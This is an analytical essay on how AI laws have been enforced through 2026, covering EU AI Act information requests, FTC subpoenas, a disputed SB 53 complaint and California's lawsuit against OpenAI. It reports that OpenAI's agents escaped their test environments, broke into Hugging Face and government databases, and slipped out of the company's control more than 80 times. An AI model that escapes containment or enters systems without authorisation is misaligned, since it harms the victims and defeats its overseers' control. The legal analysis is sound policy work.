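Courts already decide cases on uncertain expert evidence, including a case about a legal cutoff on a test score. Florida used to let prisoners facing execution present further evidence of intellectual disability only if they had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that Florida had to allow for the test's margin of error, about five points either way, and let Hall present other evidence.

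An AI law could work the same way. A score near the limit would lead to a closer examination instead of an automatic verdict, and the regulator could also consider expert assessments, internal messages and records of how people had used the model. But psychologists know the margin of error of an IQ test because they have given it to large numbers of people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing how cheating was treated moved the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

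American judges also check an expert's methods before a jury hears the evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is and whether specialists generally accept it. Many capability tests would do badly on the error rate. A prosecutor who relied on METR's time horizon would also have to explain why METR doesn't consider the figure robust.

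Courts are more flexible about preventing harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol, although the evidence that lead from car exhausts harmed people was incomplete. The statute let officials act against a danger, and the judges did not require proof of injury first. An AI regulator with similar powers could probably rely on imperfect tests and expert judgment to demand safeguards or delay a release, if it explained its reasoning.

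A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and no honest expert could have provided that proof that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded a 24-hour limit. A charge of hiding test results would be much easier to prove.

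## How AI laws have been enforced so far

Authorities in Europe and the United States have used legal powers against AI developers without first showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold defined in law. Most have only demanded information. By early December 2026, a few had stopped a model or sued its developer, but no fine under a law written for the most advanced models was publicly known.

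### Information requests from the European Commission

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. So far it has publicly used only its mildest power, which is to ask questions.

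The European Commission sent its first requests under the EU AI Act in the last week of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, mainly about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the replies of more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, which seems to merge the two sets and makes the safety inquiry look larger than it was.

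It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for some AI systems, but calls information requests under the AI Act legally binding. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with a request, with no exception for simple requests. The requests were therefore probably binding, but this could still be disputed in court.

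The companies replied, and in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that her officials were still analysing the answers. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), they had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had received some incident reports but had learned of other cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Defining dangerous capability in law would not have given her officials the number of break-ins.

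Officials may also have to argue about whether the Act applies at all. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. If judges reject that reading, the Commission may be unable to punish a developer for what an unreleased model did, however dangerous the model was. But OpenAI had released one of the two models involved in the attack, which may give officials another argument.

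By early December, four months after the powers took effect, no order or fine against a model developer was publicly known. The Commission took longer than that to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a similar law for online platforms. It sent X its first formal request in October 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, 26 months later. At the same pace, a fine following the August requests would come in October 2028.

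### American subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, and a spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

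The marketing is relevant because the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that falsely tells customers it tests AI agents in a sealed environment under constant supervision has misled them, however good the agents are at hacking. The agency can therefore ask for the company's records without first deciding how capable the models are.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office later complained in court that the company had sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

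OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. The admission still shows what a regulator can learn by asking, since no outsider could have counted those incidents.

### Orders that stopped a model

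Orders to stop are much rarer. The export controls that halted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 are the clearest recent case.

An older example comes from Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the company's models, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after improving its privacy information and adding an age check. The authority could act quickly because it was enforcing an existing data protection law, which did not require it to know what the model could do. Because the law covered only personal data, it would have been useless against a model that complied with it but could help someone build a biological weapon.

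### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Senate Bill 53 allows the attorney general to seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The state had an early opportunity to use this power when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

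The group, the Midas Project, relied on OpenAI's own classification of the model. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "High" cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as having reached that level, which it had never done at a launch before. Its framework linked that level to safeguards against misalignment, measures to contain a model that deceives its operators or works against them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards.

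OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

Suppose a hospital requires masks on any ward it has labelled infectious. A doctor enters one without a mask, and the hospital then says the rule only applied to wards where patients were coughing. That may be a sensible rule, but visitors would reasonably ask why the hospital didn't put that on the sign.

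The two readings would require very different evidence. On the watchdog's reading, an investigator could compare the framework with the company's launch documents and check whether the safeguards were in place, without having to test the model. OpenAI's reading would also require the investigator to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The investigator could then face the same difficulty METR had in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol.

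OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour has less opportunity to cause trouble by itself. But the company could easily have written the second condition into its framework before the release. Judges usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they interpret an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI. A published safety framework that carries civil penalties is neither a contract nor a criminal law, so we don't know which approach a Californian judge would take.

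The attorney general has taken no known public action on this complaint, and no other case brought directly under SB 53 is known. His office may have investigated privately, agreed with OpenAI, or lacked the staff to pursue the matter. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The complaint came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

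OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face break-in.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but relied on much older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fills a town with smoke.

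Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, although the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The older laws have an advantage in this case because the main model in the attack may fall below SB 53's compute threshold. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any business, so Bonta's lawyers don't have to prove how much computing power OpenAI used.

The plaintiffs have to prove what OpenAI promised and what it did. They allege that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but removed protections from them during experiments and then missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

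The models' capabilities still matter to the case, because the state argues that OpenAI knew its models could break into networks and should have foreseen an attack. But the state can try to prove this from the company's own warnings and records. A court does not need a minimum hacking score to decide whether a company ignored a danger it had described.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That response could help the company argue that the failure was hard to avoid, but it could also encourage the state to investigate the other laboratories.

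Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the company would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, these penalties would total no more than $400,000.

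The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court accepted a count of about 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a company could still pay more under the older law if the judge counted enough violations.

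No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims. They are not the first that states have brought against OpenAI under general law. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued in October. These cases mostly concern ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, including children, rather than whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

### What general law can and cannot do

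General laws can be enforced without defining AI capabilities because they apply to conduct. A consumer protection case depends on whether a company misled people or exposed them to unreasonable harm, and a computer-misuse case depends on whether somebody entered a system without permission. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents entered foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Whether they had permission doesn't depend on how they would score in a hacking test.

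California's civil suit also partly avoids the question of whose intent counts when software does the hacking. California claims that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without authorisation, so the state does not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to attack Hugging Face.

American courts have allowed similarly broad enforcement in cybersecurity. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued Wyndham for failing to protect customers' data properly. Wyndham objected that the agency had never told companies exactly what security they needed. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case continue, ruling that the ban on unfair practices gave the company enough notice, especially after the second break-in.

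In 2018, another federal appeals court limited this power. It set aside an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not say clearly enough what the company had to do. A broad law can therefore be enough to start a case, but the resulting court order may need to be much more detailed. Neither decision binds California's courts, but Bonta will probably have to explain what makes a test environment secure to get an enforceable order.

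This would be a bigger problem for a private lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups, which also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, want to halt the development of new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. These quotations may persuade a judge that the danger is serious, but they don't identify which models to stop, so an order would still need a test, such as a limit on training compute or a list of named projects. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property.

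General law is usually enforced after an incident, because the incident provides the evidence. A court can sometimes forbid a nuisance before it does damage, and a false promise about safety may be unlawful even if nothing goes wrong. But before July 2026, an outsider could not easily have known that OpenAI's test environment leaked. If Bonta had sued in May, he would probably have had little more than a suspicion to show a judge.

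Hugging Face was still in business when the state went to court, but a lawsuit would do little for the victims of a pandemic as costly as the one Ball imagined. Duties to test models and report incidents are more useful against such dangers because they can give officials evidence earlier.

### What has held enforcement back

A missing or disputed definition has caused trouble in three of these cases, though only one concerned a capability. In Europe, the Institute for Law & AI suspected that uncertainty over what counts as a "serious incident" may have discouraged OpenAI from reporting its agents' behaviour in May. The Commission also has to defend its view that the Act can apply to a model that escapes during testing. The capability dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, whose developer had written the unclear threshold itself. No public action followed, but it isn't known whether the ambiguity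 was the reason.

Timing explains more of the enforcement record than definitions do. The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The duties had applied since August 2025, so a court may have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did before the Commission had the power to fine. Companies have longer to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

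Lack of information has been at least as serious a problem as lack of staff. Even with a subpoena, Bonta could not learn how many incidents there had been. Virkkunen's officials asked the same question, and the companies may not have had a full answer. More staff might help an authority analyse what it receives, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff shortages have stopped any particular case.

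Political will is just as hard to measure. The number of suits against OpenAI shows that many American states are ready to act when they can identify someone who has been hurt, but not whether they would act against a model that had harmed nobody.

The export controls and the binding American subpoenas are both evidence against the strong claim that no enforcement of any kind is possible without a definition of dangerous capabilities. There is much less evidence about punishment, since no court of appeal has reviewed a fine or prison sentence for a dangerous capability. The record may also understate how much a missing definition matters, because officials who drop a case after finding that a statute doesn't cover a worrying model will rarely announce it.

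Most cases so far began with something a company had done or failed to do. The Commission has not yet tried to keep a model off the market on the basis of an evaluation suggesting that it could help terrorists. If it does, the developer will have good reason to challenge the evaluation, and judges will have to decide how much proof the Act requires.
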